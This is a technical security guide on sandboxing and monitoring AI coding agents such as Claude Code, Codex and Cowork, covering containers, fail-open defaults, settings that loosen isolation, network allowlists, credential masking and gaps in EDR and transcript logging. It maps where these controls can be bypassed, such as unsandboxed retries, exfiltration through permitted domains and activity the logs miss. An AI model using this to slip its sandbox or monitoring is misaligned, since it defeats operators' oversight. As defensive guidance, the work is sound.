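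This is one user's report, but Docker's documentation and the Datadog test support the explanation. The staff member's view that removing the filter is acceptable is easier to defend on a Mac than on a Linux server. Docker Desktop runs a Mac's containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that broke out of the container would still have to break out of the virtual machine. On a server without a virtual machine, the program would be on the host itself, along with everyone else's work.

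A sandbox that starts inside a container can still cause problems. In *Sandbox in Dev Container*, commands couldn't write to the project folder, even though the sandbox allowed it, because the files belonged to one user and the commands ran as another. One suggested fix is to make the two users the same, which keeps the sandbox on.

### Running a weaker inner sandbox

Claude Code has a mode for containers where bubblewrap can't mount a fresh `/proc`. In this mode, the sandbox gives commands the container's existing `/proc`, which exposes information about other processes that a fresh one would hide. This can include the arguments of running programs and, for programs under the same user account, environment variables, and build systems often put passwords in both.

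Anthropic's manual warns that the mode "considerably weakens security" and tells operators to use it only when something else provides the isolation they need. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* presents it as the normal way to limit individual commands inside an unprivileged container, which is consistent with the warning because the container provides that isolation. Even so, the operator shouldn't assume that the inner sandbox is as strong as it would be without this mode.

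The weaker mode may still not be enough in some containers. It solves the problem with `/proc`, but bubblewrap still needs a user namespace when an ordinary account runs it. An operator who keeps Docker's default filter should therefore test whether the sandbox starts. If it doesn't, Claude Code can, by default, run commands without a sandbox.

In February 2026 OpenAI also made Codex retry automatically without the fresh `/proc` when the host or container forbids the mount. With Claude Code, someone has to turn on the weaker mode, which at least leaves a record of the decision in the settings. The automatic retry is more convenient, but an operator might not realise that commands can read more on one machine than on another.

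An inner sandbox that used only Landlock would avoid the conflict, since Landlock doesn't need namespaces. Codex still includes an older sandbox built around Landlock, but OpenAI keeps it off by default. Even when it's on, Codex uses it only for file rules it can express. If the rules forbid a folder inside a writable one, for example, Codex still uses bubblewrap to keep that exception. Cursor likewise needs more than Landlock to hide ignored files inside a project.

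### Relying on the container alone

When a container blocks Codex's sandbox, OpenAI advises using the container for isolation and running Codex without its sandbox. For development containers, OpenAI says the operator can keep the sandbox if the container grants the necessary privileges, or switch it off if the container is meant to be the security boundary.

OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap, so it can support either option. It also has a firewall that limits outbound connections. OpenAI says the container needs extra network privileges at startup to install the firewall. An operator who withheld those privileges would have to enforce the network limits somewhere else.

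Without the inner sandbox, everything in the container is exposed to the commands the agent runs. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. It therefore recommends running Codex this way only for trusted repositories and tells operators to monitor what it does. This advice doesn't help operators who use a container because the code may be untrustworthy. They would have to keep credentials out of the container or find a way to make the inner sandbox work.

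A scientific programming group at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development relies on the container rather than Codex's own sandbox. NICHD-BSPC's *Configuration and credential files* says that the sandbox "does not work well inside a container" and that the container is the security boundary. The group's launch program turns the sandbox off each time it starts a container. The group advises against turning it off in Codex's settings file, because a user might later run Codex directly on their own machine, where the sandbox would still be needed.

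That precaution is worth copying because the launch program mounts the user's Codex folder in the container, so the container and the laptop share the same settings. A permanent change made for the container would silently remove the sandbox from the laptop too.

The group's example settings also require the user to approve each command. This adds a check that the container can't provide, although people tend to approve nearly everything after enough prompts. The mounts that NICHD-BSPC lists include the agents' login files and, for some agents, the folder that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud. If the user approved a hostile command, the container would protect the rest of the machine but not those accounts.

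### Whether a second layer is worth the cost

When both layers work, they protect against different failures. The inner sandbox restricts what a harmful command can do, and the container still limits the damage if the harness has a flaw or an MCP server is malicious.

Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends this combination for coding agents. He would use a simple inner sandbox with detailed rules, mostly to protect files in the home directory, and put it in a container with a disposable system disk. The container would then confine the damage he expects careless use to cause eventually. He suggests running the container with gVisor, Google software that adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel.

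Sakkinen's argument assumes that the operator can have both layers at full strength. But if the operator has to remove Docker's filter to make the inner sandbox work, every process in the container can make the system calls it blocked, while only the agent's commands run inside the inner sandbox. A malicious MCP server would then have access to more of the kernel and face no new restriction. The container alone would have protected the operator better against that threat.

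Whether to loosen Docker's filter so that the inner sandbox can run depends largely on what is in the container and what else runs on the same kernel. Attacks on the kernel are probably much rarer than agents running a bad command, but a successful one can reach the host and every other container on it. On a shared build server, keeping the filter and omitting the inner sandbox is usually safer if the container is temporary and holds no lasting credentials. If the agent has to keep valuable credentials in the container, the inner sandbox is more useful, and a narrow exception for namespaces may be justified. Removing the whole filter is hard to justify on a shared machine. A virtual machine would give the agent its own kernel and make the namespace exception less risky.

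Administrators have long argued about whether to loosen a system's security for one program. In *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a thread on the Linux Containers forum about a related Ubuntu restriction, one participant writes that turning off security features to run a particular program "should never be the accepted answer." According to the same thread, the restriction breaks nearly all container managers that depend on user namespaces. An operator who refused every exception would have to give up useful isolation tools along with the agent's sandbox.

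Regulated organisations may have less freedom to make exceptions. Tenable's *5.21 Ensure the default seccomp profile is not Disabled* covers an auditable item in a Docker security benchmark. Under the benchmark, operators should keep the filter unless it causes a problem for their application, and a custom profile is recommended where the default blocks calls they need. The Cursor user could probably justify a custom profile under that rule, but would first have to know which calls the sandbox needs, and only Cursor is well placed to identify them.

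Makers of browser software have faced the same problem. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a user asks why a packaged version of Chrome always runs in its container with Chrome's own sandbox off. A maintainer replies that the project turns the sandbox off because the project doesn't supply a seccomp profile, and calls this a common pitfall. If agent vendors published profiles, operators would not have to find the necessary system calls by trial and error. Every process in the container could still make those calls, but the operator and the auditor would know exactly which calls were allowed.

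## Finding what the vendor's sandbox leaves out and who can switch it off

An inner sandbox that starts correctly still covers only part of what an agent does. Some of the agent's tools bypass it by design, and users, project files and administrators can change its settings. An operator relying on the sandbox has to find out which actions it restricts, what happens when it fails, and which settings take priority.

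### What runs inside and outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic also documents what it leaves out.

| Part of Claude Code | Inside the sandbox? | What limits it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Yes | |
| Shell commands from sub-agents | Yes, if the main session is sandboxed | |
| Built-in file and web tools | No | Permission rules |
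| Hooks, local MCP servers, plugin monitors | No | Only the user's own rights |
| Helper commands, such as one that supplies an API key | No | Only the user's own rights |
| Commands the user types into the session | Usually not | Only the user's own rights |
| Control of the screen | No | A prompt for each application |

Operators can easily miss that the sandbox restricts shell commands but not Claude's built-in tools. If an operator hides a folder with the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's file-reading tool still can. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. In its guidance, the University of Vermont warns that a control on one route to a file may not cover the other. It recommends a permission rule for any path that Claude should never touch, because users cannot reverse an administrator's denial.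 Claude Code also adds the paths in these rules to the sandbox's configuration, so one rule can cover both shell commands and built-in tools.

Hooks and MCP servers are harder to confine because, according to Anthropic, they are separate processes that run unconstrained on the host. To restrict them, the operator has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox software that Anthropic publishes separately.

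Codex's sandbox covers more of the agent's own tools. OpenAI says it applies to built-in file operations as well as the commands Codex starts. OpenAI's description doesn't mention hooks or local MCP servers, so an operator shouldn't assume the sandbox restricts them. Codex does require approval for any MCP tool call labelled as destructive, but this depends on the tool's author labelling it honestly.

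On Windows, Codex has the reverse of Claude Code's gap. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, administrators can forbid Codex to read particular files, but when Codex runs natively on Windows, the rule applies to its file tools and not to shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows, so a Windows user who wants it has to run Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

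An operator can check much of this directly. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few test commands and declining any offer to retry them outside the sandbox. Typing the same commands into the session is not a reliable test, because commands entered that way usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any chosen program under its sandbox. To test whether MCP servers are confined, the operator could install a harmless one that tries to write a file outside the project, and see whether the file appears.

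### Defaults that leave commands unsandboxed

When a protection cannot start, software fails open if it runs anyway and fails closed if it refuses to run. The two products differ in which they do by default, and in whether the sandbox is on in the first place.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | No; `sandbox.enabled` turns it on | Yes; `sandbox_mode` changes it |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it, unless `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is true | A startup warning on Linux; a weaker sandbox on Windows |
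| Can a blocked command run outside it? | Yes, if approved; setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents retries | Yes, if approved; setting `approval_policy` to `never` stops the requests |

Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox when a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. This is convenient for a developer with a new laptop, who can use the agent before installing everything. But on a build server, a missing package could leave every command unsandboxed for months without anyone noticing.

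Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead, but this may not be enough in a container that blocks what bubblewrap needs. Anthropic says individual commands fail with an error in that case. Claude may then propose rerunning them outside the sandbox, so the operator also has to disable those retries.

Anthropic calls this retry outside the sandbox an escape hatch for tools that don't work inside it. Approval depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", in auto mode a classifier decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. A permission rule can also approve the retry. If a developer has allowed a command so that they aren't asked about it every time, the same rule lets that command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

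By default, most sandboxed commands in Claude Code run without an approval prompt. An operator who wants both the sandbox and the prompts has to set `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to false.

When a task needs to go beyond Codex's sandbox, Codex asks the user for approval, or asks a second AI agent if the user has chosen automatic review. According to OpenAI, the action doesn't run if the reviewing agent crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer. In the desktop app, automatic review and full access each appear in the permissions menu only after the user enables them in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language page on permissions. The app greys out any mode that the user's organisation forbids.

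Even with these defaults, some Codex commands may run outside the sandbox without approval. Users and administrators can write rules for particular commands, and OpenAI does this for its own engineers. Its published examples let Codex view pull requests on GitHub and read logs from Kubernetes. Narrow rules like these are probably safer than a wider sandbox, but an operator has to read them as well as the sandbox settings.

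### Managed settings and the lists that users can extend

An organisation with many developers can't rely on each of them to choose the right sandbox options. An administrator can set these options centrally through Claude Code's managed settings, either in a file on each machine or from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's basic example configuration turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, and prevents it from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

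Each of those options has a single value, so the administrator's value replaces the user's. For lists, Claude Code instead combines the entries from every settings file it loads. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* (an earlier version of the manual, from May 2026) gives the example of an administrator who allows commands to write to `/opt/company-tools` and a user who adds `~/.kube`. Commands can then write to both folders.

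Merging is harmless for lists of forbidden files, since an extra entry only narrows access, but for lists of permitted files or domains it lets a user allow more than the administrator intended. Anthropic provides settings that prevent this for some lists. With `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, only the administrator can make exceptions to the folders that commands may not read, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for network destinations. If the administrator configures any of the sandbox's file restrictions, users also can no longer turn off file isolation as a whole.

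There is no such lock for `allowWrite`, which lists extra folders that commands may write to, or for `excludedCommands`, which lists commands that run outside the sandbox. A developer can therefore exempt a command in their own settings even where the organisation requires the sandbox. The exempted command goes through the normal permission checks and then runs with the developer's full access.

This is reasonable if the sandbox is meant to restrain the agent on behalf of a developer the organisation trusts. As Anthropic points out, the developer can already run any command in an ordinary terminal. But an exemption added for convenience applies to every later command that matches it, including ones the agent chooses after reading hostile text. An organisation that doesn't want developers to decide what to exempt needs a boundary outside Claude Code.

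Requiring the sandbox also causes problems in organisations that use Windows alongside other operating systems. Settings sent from Anthropic's servers go to every user, and if they require the sandbox, Claude Code exits at startup on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't run. The administrator can either install the settings only on macOS and Linux machines, which leaves Windows users without the sandbox, or have Windows users work in WSL2 or a container.

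### What a project's own files can change

Claude Code also reads settings from files inside a project, so a team can share a working configuration, including exceptions for tools that don't run well in the sandbox. However, developers often open projects written by strangers, who can then influence the sandbox that is supposed to contain their code.

In the May 2026 manual, Anthropic presented merging as a convenience, noting that "users and projects can extend the list". It later restricted this. From version 2.1.282, Claude Code ignored a project's list of excluded commands if the organisation required the sandbox. Version 2.1.285 extended this to the other project settings that loosen the sandbox. It also stopped projects from turning unsandboxed retries back on after a user had disabled them in their own settings.

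The stricter treatment applies only when the sandbox is what Anthropic calls "admin-required". An administrator can make it so by disabling retries in managed settings, but must turn on the sandbox separately. In other sessions, a project can still exclude commands from the sandbox, although it can't turn off file isolation.

Even when an administrator requires the sandbox, a project can add restrictions. It can also set whether sandboxed commands run without prompts, unless the administrator has fixed that value. The project's permission rules still apply to Claude's file and web tools. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust a folder before acting on the settings inside it, a change Anthropic made after researchers reported vulnerabilities in the earlier behaviour.

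The new rules may lead some developers to make broader exceptions. If a tool needs access to another folder or network destination, a team can no longer allow it in the project's files. Anthropic tells developers to put the exception in their personal settings instead, where it applies to every project they open. Claude Code also saves the answer to personal settings when a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a network destination. An administrator can avoid much of this by putting the exceptions for approved tools in managed settings, though someone then has to keep that list up to date.

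### Administrator requirements in Codex

In Codex, OpenAI separates managed defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't override. Codex restores the defaults at the next launch. If a user picks a value that the requirements forbid, OpenAI says, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user. A sandbox mode that an operator puts in the defaults file may therefore not bind users, although Codex still treats that setting as a requirement in files written for older versions.

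Codex administrators can set requirements that list the sandbox modes and approval policies users may choose. Leaving out the full-access mode also blocks the command-line option that turns off both the sandbox and approvals. Administrators can also restrict MCP servers to an approved list. Codex then enables a server only if its name and its identity (its launch command or web address) both match an entry, and an empty list disables all servers. Administrators can allow only the organisation's own hooks, but they have to install the scripts separately.

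Several of these controls are stricter than merged lists. An administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require approval for it, but cannot allow one, and when rules conflict, Codex applies the most restrictive. OpenAI says that when administrators restrict permission profiles, Codex denies every profile not on their list, including any that future versions add. An operator therefore doesn't have to check each release for new, looser profiles, but may have to update the list before developers can use a new one they need.

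Requirements can come from OpenAI's servers, from preferences set through a Mac's device management system, or from a file on the machine. When two sources set the same field, Codex gives priority to the server, then to the Mac's managed preferences, then to the file. A lower-priority source can set only the fields that higher-priority sources leave unset.

The server version can fail open. If Codex finds no valid saved copy of the requirements and then fails to download them, OpenAI says it continues without them. A laptop in regular use will usually have a saved copy, but a container that starts from a clean image has none, so it depends on the download every time. Codex fetches these requirements for users who sign in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account, so an automated job that uses an API key presumably doesn't get them.

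Operators can reduce this risk by also putting the most important limits in the system file, which Codex can read without a download. On Linux, the agent's account should not have permission to change that file. Organisations with several user groups should also check how the server assigns requirements. A user who belongs to more than one group gets only the first matching set, and Codex does not fill gaps in that set from the others.

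### Why Codex's Windows sandbox needs an administrator

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users could either approve nearly every command or let it run everything without restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built a Windows sandbox.

Windows already had several isolation tools, but none suited a coding agent. AppContainer works for applications whose access needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may have to run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so Codex couldn't use it to work directly on the user's project with the user's own tools. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on the Home edition of Windows. A third option, based on trust levels for files and programs, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the computer.

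OpenAI's first prototype was meant to work without administrator rights. It used a type of restricted process that Windows lets write to a file only if both the real user and one of a few identities attached to the process have permission. Codex created one of these identities for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder, except for protected folders such as `.git`.

Limiting network access was harder because changing Windows Firewall requires administrator rights. The prototype instead changed the settings that common tools read when they start, so their connections would fail. Programs that ignored those settings could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says OpenAI did not design it to withstand hostile code.

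Even with administrator rights, OpenAI needed to run the sandboxed commands under a different account so that a firewall rule could apply only to them. The commands ran under the developer's own account, and a rule for that account would have cut off everything else the developer was doing. A rule for a particular program, such as Python, would have blocked the developer's own use of it too.

The redesigned sandbox creates two local Windows accounts and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Codex runs each command under the account that matches that command's network permission. Setup requires an administrator's approval, but Codex then runs with ordinary rights. Because one Windows user normally can't read another's files, setup also has to give the new accounts read access to the user's folder and to common system folders.

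For an outside operator, the new design provides a real network limit, but company security policies can prevent its setup. OpenAI's *Windows* lists the usual causes of failure, including policies that forbid new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts need. When setup fails, Codex falls back to a weaker sandbox, which uses the prototype's approach to the network. Codex notifies the user of the switch, but the user can keep working.

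A tightly managed company laptop can therefore have a weaker agent sandbox than a developer's personal machine. OpenAI recommends that companies allow the full setup and treat the weaker mode as temporary. The security team has to approve two extra accounts and a firewall rule on each machine. That seems a small burden for a network limit that works whether or not a program complies with it. Companies may also have to install PowerShell system-wide. *Codex tip*, a post on OpenAI's forum, explains that the sandbox account may be unable to start a copy from the Microsoft Store, because Windows installs that copy for one user.

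Microsoft has since begun building isolation for agents into Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers specify an agent's limits and has Windows enforce them. OpenAI is one of the partners on MXC. Companies will be able to require some kinds of MXC isolation through the system they already use to manage their devices. This would give operators more control over a boundary that vendors have so far had to build themselves.

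Codex gained optional support for MXC in September 2026, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a list of one developer's changes to the program. MXC is off by default. If a user explicitly selects it and it isn't available, Codex does not switch to another sandbox. But the requirement that administrators use to restrict the choice between the two older modes doesn't cover MXC, so an administrator who had allowed only the stronger of those modes would have to consider MXC separately.

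### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop

Claude Cowork, including its agent loop of model requests and tool calls, originally ran entirely inside its virtual machine. Anthropic explains that this version, unlike Claude Code, had no process outside the virtual machine authorized to grant an exception.

Cowork used to become unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, but kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user find the cause. Unlike Claude Code's default, this change improves reliability without letting commands run unprotected when the isolation fails.

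Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can use. That is a good argument for the code, but the harness, which used to run inside the virtual machine, now runs outside it. The virtual machine therefore can't contain the consequences of a flaw in the harness, and an operator who wants protection against such a flaw has to put a boundary around the desktop application.

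Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to run directly on the user's computer anyway because they needed to communicate with programs there, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. An organisation that had counted on the virtual machine to confine them has to vet each server or isolate it some other way.

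## Limiting network access and credentials while keeping the agent visible

An operator can restrict an agent's file access quite tightly but can rarely cut off its network connection. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so a disconnected agent can't do anything. The agent may also need to reach other servers to log in, update, install plugins and report errors. The operator has to find out which connections the agent needs, block the rest, and keep secrets away from any program that can still send data out.

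### Which servers an agent needs

Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists the hosts that Claude Code contacts and the purpose of each. Some hosts are needed only for certain features or login methods.

| Host | Purpose | When an operator can block it |
|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Model requests | When a cloud provider supplies the model, with some exceptions |
| `claude.ai`, `platform.claude.com` | Login with an Anthropic account | When nobody logs in that way |
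| `downloads.claude.ai` | Installer, updates, plugin programs | When the operator distributes Claude Code itself and nobody needs those plugins |
| `raw.githubusercontent.com` | Release notes, plugin install counts | When users can do without them |
| `bridge.claudeusercontent.com` | Link to the Chrome extension | When nobody uses the extension |
| Two Datadog hosts | Optional telemetry | Always |

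The telemetry is on by default. Anthropic says setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` stops traffic to both Datadog hosts. A 2025 version of Anthropic's list included telemetry and error-reporting hosts among the required addresses, so an operator who copied it into a firewall may still be allowing traffic that Claude Code doesn't need.

If the model comes from a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, model requests and logins go to that provider, but Claude Code may still make a few calls to Anthropic. Its web-fetching tool contacts Anthropic to check whether a domain is safe, unless a setting turns the check off. When an organisation runs its own gateway for model requests, the check for whether "fast mode" is available still goes directly to Anthropic, bypassing the gateway.

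OpenAI's list is harder to trim because it covers ChatGPT as a whole. *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* has 29 entries, including wildcards for everything under `openai.com` and `chatgpt.com`, and hosts belonging to companies that handle payments, customer support and error reports. The only requirement specific to Codex is a two-way WebSocket connection to `chatgpt.com` that stays open. Codex alone probably needs far fewer hosts, but OpenAI leaves the operator to work out which.

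Augment Code, another maker of coding agents, recommends in *Network configuration* that operators use a wildcard to allow its whole domain through the firewall. Operators then don't have to update the rule whenever Augment adds a service, but agents can reach the new service before anyone at the operator has reviewed it.

Many organisations also require outbound traffic to pass through a company proxy, a server that makes connections on other programs' behalf. According to *Behind the Corporate Firewall* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex began sending login and model traffic through the system proxies on macOS and Windows only in July 2026. Claude Code reads proxy settings from environment variables, but its background agents may miss them because one long-lived process hosts all of a user's background agents and inherits the variables of whichever terminal started it. Anthropic therefore recommends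 putting the proxy address in a settings file.

### How an allowlist works, and what it misses

Claude Code's sandbox uses its own local proxy to enforce the list of domains that commands may reach. According to Anthropic, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, and sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything except the proxy. Claude Code puts the proxy's address in environment variables, which programs such as curl and npm read. These programs send the proxy the name of the destination host, and the proxy checks it against the list.

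Programs that ignore those variables, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, can't connect even to an allowed host. Tools that don't use TCP, such as `ping`, also fail. Git over SSH works on Linux but not on macOS. Developers may not suspect the sandbox, because the error looks like a network fault or a failed name lookup. When a program does use the proxy but its host isn't on the list, a prompt or a refusal from the proxy makes the cause clearer.

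When a database client doesn't work in the sandbox, Anthropic's remedy is to run that command outside it. A script that needed only one port on one server then has the developer's full access to files and the network. This exception does less harm if the operator has an outer firewall that allows connections only to the necessary database.

The list is also less strict in some modes than an operator might expect. In bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, sandboxed commands can reach unlisted hosts unless someone has set `strictAllowlist` or an administrator has locked the list. Codex is stricter by default and gives commands no network access. But according to OpenAI, turning access on makes it unrestricted unless the operator also enables a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. That feature's list of allowed domains starts empty.

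OpenAI (2026) describes how the company limits Codex on its own staff's machines. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Approval helps when the operator can't predict every site a developer will need, but it brings back the problem of people approving requests too readily.

All these lists apply to the commands an agent runs. The harness connects to the vendor separately, from outside the inner sandbox. A firewall around the whole agent has to let that traffic through, and an ordinary firewall can't distinguish the harness from a command running beside it, so commands can reach the vendor's servers too. Fedele's *Running Claude Code in a Corporate Network Sandbox* describes a stricter setup, where a company's gateway applies different rules to different programs. Getting Claude Code to work there meant tracing every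 network call it made.

Even a correct list of allowed domains doesn't show what a program sends to them. TLS, the encryption used for most web traffic, hides the contents of a connection, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt them by default, so it can't tell a download from an upload. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as `github.com` can let data out, and that the proxy relies on a hostname supplied by the program. After a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain allows every function reachable there.

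Operators who need to see the contents of traffic can use a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again. This works only if programs trust the proxy's certificate. Claude Code normally accepts certificates from the operating system's store, so it works with many company inspection systems without further changes. OpenAI, however, advises companies to turn off inspection for its domains if possible, and warns that inspection can interrupt the WebSocket connections Codex uses. Following that advice would leave the operator unable to inspect the connection that carries its source code to the vendor. An inspecting proxy also needs strong protection, because it handles every prompt and file in readable form.

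If traffic goes through the company's proxy instead of Claude Code's, Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to it. If Claude Code's proxy forwards the traffic to the company's proxy, the lists still apply, but Claude Code skips its check for hostnames that resolve to local addresses. Those addresses include the one from which many cloud machines obtain credentials, so the company's proxy should refuse connections to local addresses itself.

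### Giving the agent a placeholder instead of a secret

An agent that pushes code or calls a company's internal service needs a credential, and if the agent can read that credential, it can leak it through any permitted host. Credential masking keeps the real credential out of the agent's environment. The agent holds a placeholder, which the boundary replaces with the real credential as a request leaves.

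Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents in isolation, keeps API keys away from the agent. The operator stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. Inside the sandbox, the agent sees only a value such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks whether the destination matches the key's service. If it does, the proxy writes the real key into the request's header and forwards the request.

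Claude Code can do something similar for shell commands. Its harness runs outside the sandbox, so this protects secrets from the commands but not from a flaw in the harness. Docker's version also puts the harness inside the boundary, and can keep even the model service's key out of the harness's reach.

Claude Code's masking depends on an experimental setting that lets its proxy decrypt traffic. Without that setting, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and authentication fails, but the secret is not exposed. A mistake in a file rule can expose a secret, because an operator can mask part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable on Linux. Anthropic recommends blocking files that might contain a secret when the pattern finds no match. Claude Code also protects only the files and variables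 someone has listed, and its sandbox otherwise leaves most of the computer readable.

Masked environment variables work on both Linux and macOS, but on macOS Claude Code blocks a masked file altogether, so a tool that logs in with the file stops working. On either system, requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from the secret and the request's contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads, and those fail. With Docker, the platforms differ mainly in where the host keeps the secrets. A Linux server without a keychain stores them in a file protected only by its permissions.

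An operator can build the proxy without the agent vendor's help, but parts of the design need the vendor's cooperation. The agent has to trust the proxy's certificate and accept a placeholder where it expects a key. Docker has an experimental option for agents that check a key's format when they start and for services that expect the secret in the body of a request.

An account login is harder to mask than an API key because it produces new tokens that have to stay outside the sandbox. Docker handles this separately for several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Docker's *Codex* describes a login that runs on the host and stores the tokens in the host's keychain. Docker doesn't support this for agents that other people package for its sandboxes, and logging in to an account from inside one of those sandboxes leaves the real token there. A vendor that accepts an ordinary API key therefore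 makes masking much easier.

Masking a secret prevents theft but not misuse. Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* points out that code in the sandbox never sees the key but can use it any number of times. The proxy can limit the number of calls or which parts of a service they reach. Operators can also give the agent a weaker credential. In Cowork, the user's own credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a token for one session with reduced rights. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

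### When isolation blocks the security team

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, what files they change and where they connect, and alerts the security team to suspicious activity. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent had also kept the EDR out, so from the host, all the activity inside looked like a single hypervisor process.

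Anthropic offered administrators event logs that they could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this was "not the same as live monitoring." OpenAI says that in its own practice, EDR alerts the security team to unusual activity, and Codex's logs help the team understand what the user and the agent were trying to do. Cowork's customers had logs for this purpose, but no independent alert about events inside the virtual machine.

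Anthropic has added several ways to monitor its agents since May 2026. An older help page, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, said that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which large customers use to retrieve records. The Compliance API now includes transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions. Cowork can also export events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending such records to an organisation's own collection server. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes this export as a "real-time stream" that security teams can use for alerts.

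This addresses much of the complaint about delay. But Anthropic's software produces the events, whereas EDR monitors the computer independently. If a program in the virtual machine does something the harness doesn't record, even a faster stream won't include it.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* confirms that EDR still can't inspect the virtual machine. It also says that Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, though existing desktop deployments can still run them locally. A customer that moves to cloud sessions gets more records from Anthropic than before, but its own security software can observe even less of the agent's work because the sessions run on Anthropic's servers.

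Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced a beta feature in August that sends each prompt and tool result to a server chosen by the customer, which allows or denies it. Customers can use this to stop a confidential document from reaching the model, but a tool has already run by the time the server checks its result. Anthropic says the server doesn't check the model's response or receive raw files and images.

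EDR vendors are adapting too. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) announced monitoring for Claude Code in July, arguing that conventional security tools mostly miss prompts and tool calls. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in that claim, but OpenAI's account supports it, since OpenAI's security team needs the agent's logs to interpret an EDR alert.

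### What an investigator can reconstruct

An investigator may have Cowork's event stream, a session transcript from the Compliance API, and a network log from the operator's own boundary, each of which records different things.

| Evidence | Cowork event stream | Session transcript | Boundary's network log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Text only if an administrator enables it | Yes | No |
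| The agent's tool calls | Yes; full details are optional | Yes, with long inputs shortened | No |
| Text that a tool returned | No, mainly its size and success | Yes, with long results shortened | No |
| Files that a script opened by itself | No | Only if the output mentions them | No |
| Hosts that a script contacted by itself | No | Only if the output mentions them | Yes |
| Contents of those connections | No | Only if the output includes them | Not without decryption |

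Suppose a company finds customer data on an outside server and suspects a Claude Code session on an employee's laptop. The transcript would show the employee's request, the files Claude read with its own tools, and the commands it asked to run. If one command started a build script, the transcript would include the command and whatever the script printed, but not every file the script opened or every connection it made. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that transcripts record the requests sent to Claude and its replies, "not what occurred on the device."

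The operator's boundary could supply some of the missing evidence. One version of Docker's sandbox product has a log that shows the host contacted, the rule applied, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. That might confirm a connection to the outside server, but not what the script sent. The investigator could compare times and develop a plausible explanation, but could not prove it. A leak through a permitted service would be even harder to identify because, as Anthropic notes, the log would show only an authorised call.

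Transcripts also leave out images, PDFs, system prompts, the model's reasoning and the partial answer when a user cancels a request. Some messages are labeled as history that the user's software supplied and that Anthropic couldn't match to a response it had recorded. Investigators shouldn't treat those as verified statements by the model. Anthropic doesn't remove passwords or personal data from transcripts, so access to them needs tight control.

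Operators have to turn on recording before an incident. Anthropic warns administrators that it captures transcripts of local sessions only while the Compliance API is on, and that they can't fill gaps afterwards. These transcripts last six years unless the organisation has chosen its own retention period or has Anthropic's settings for US health data, which limit storage to 30 days.

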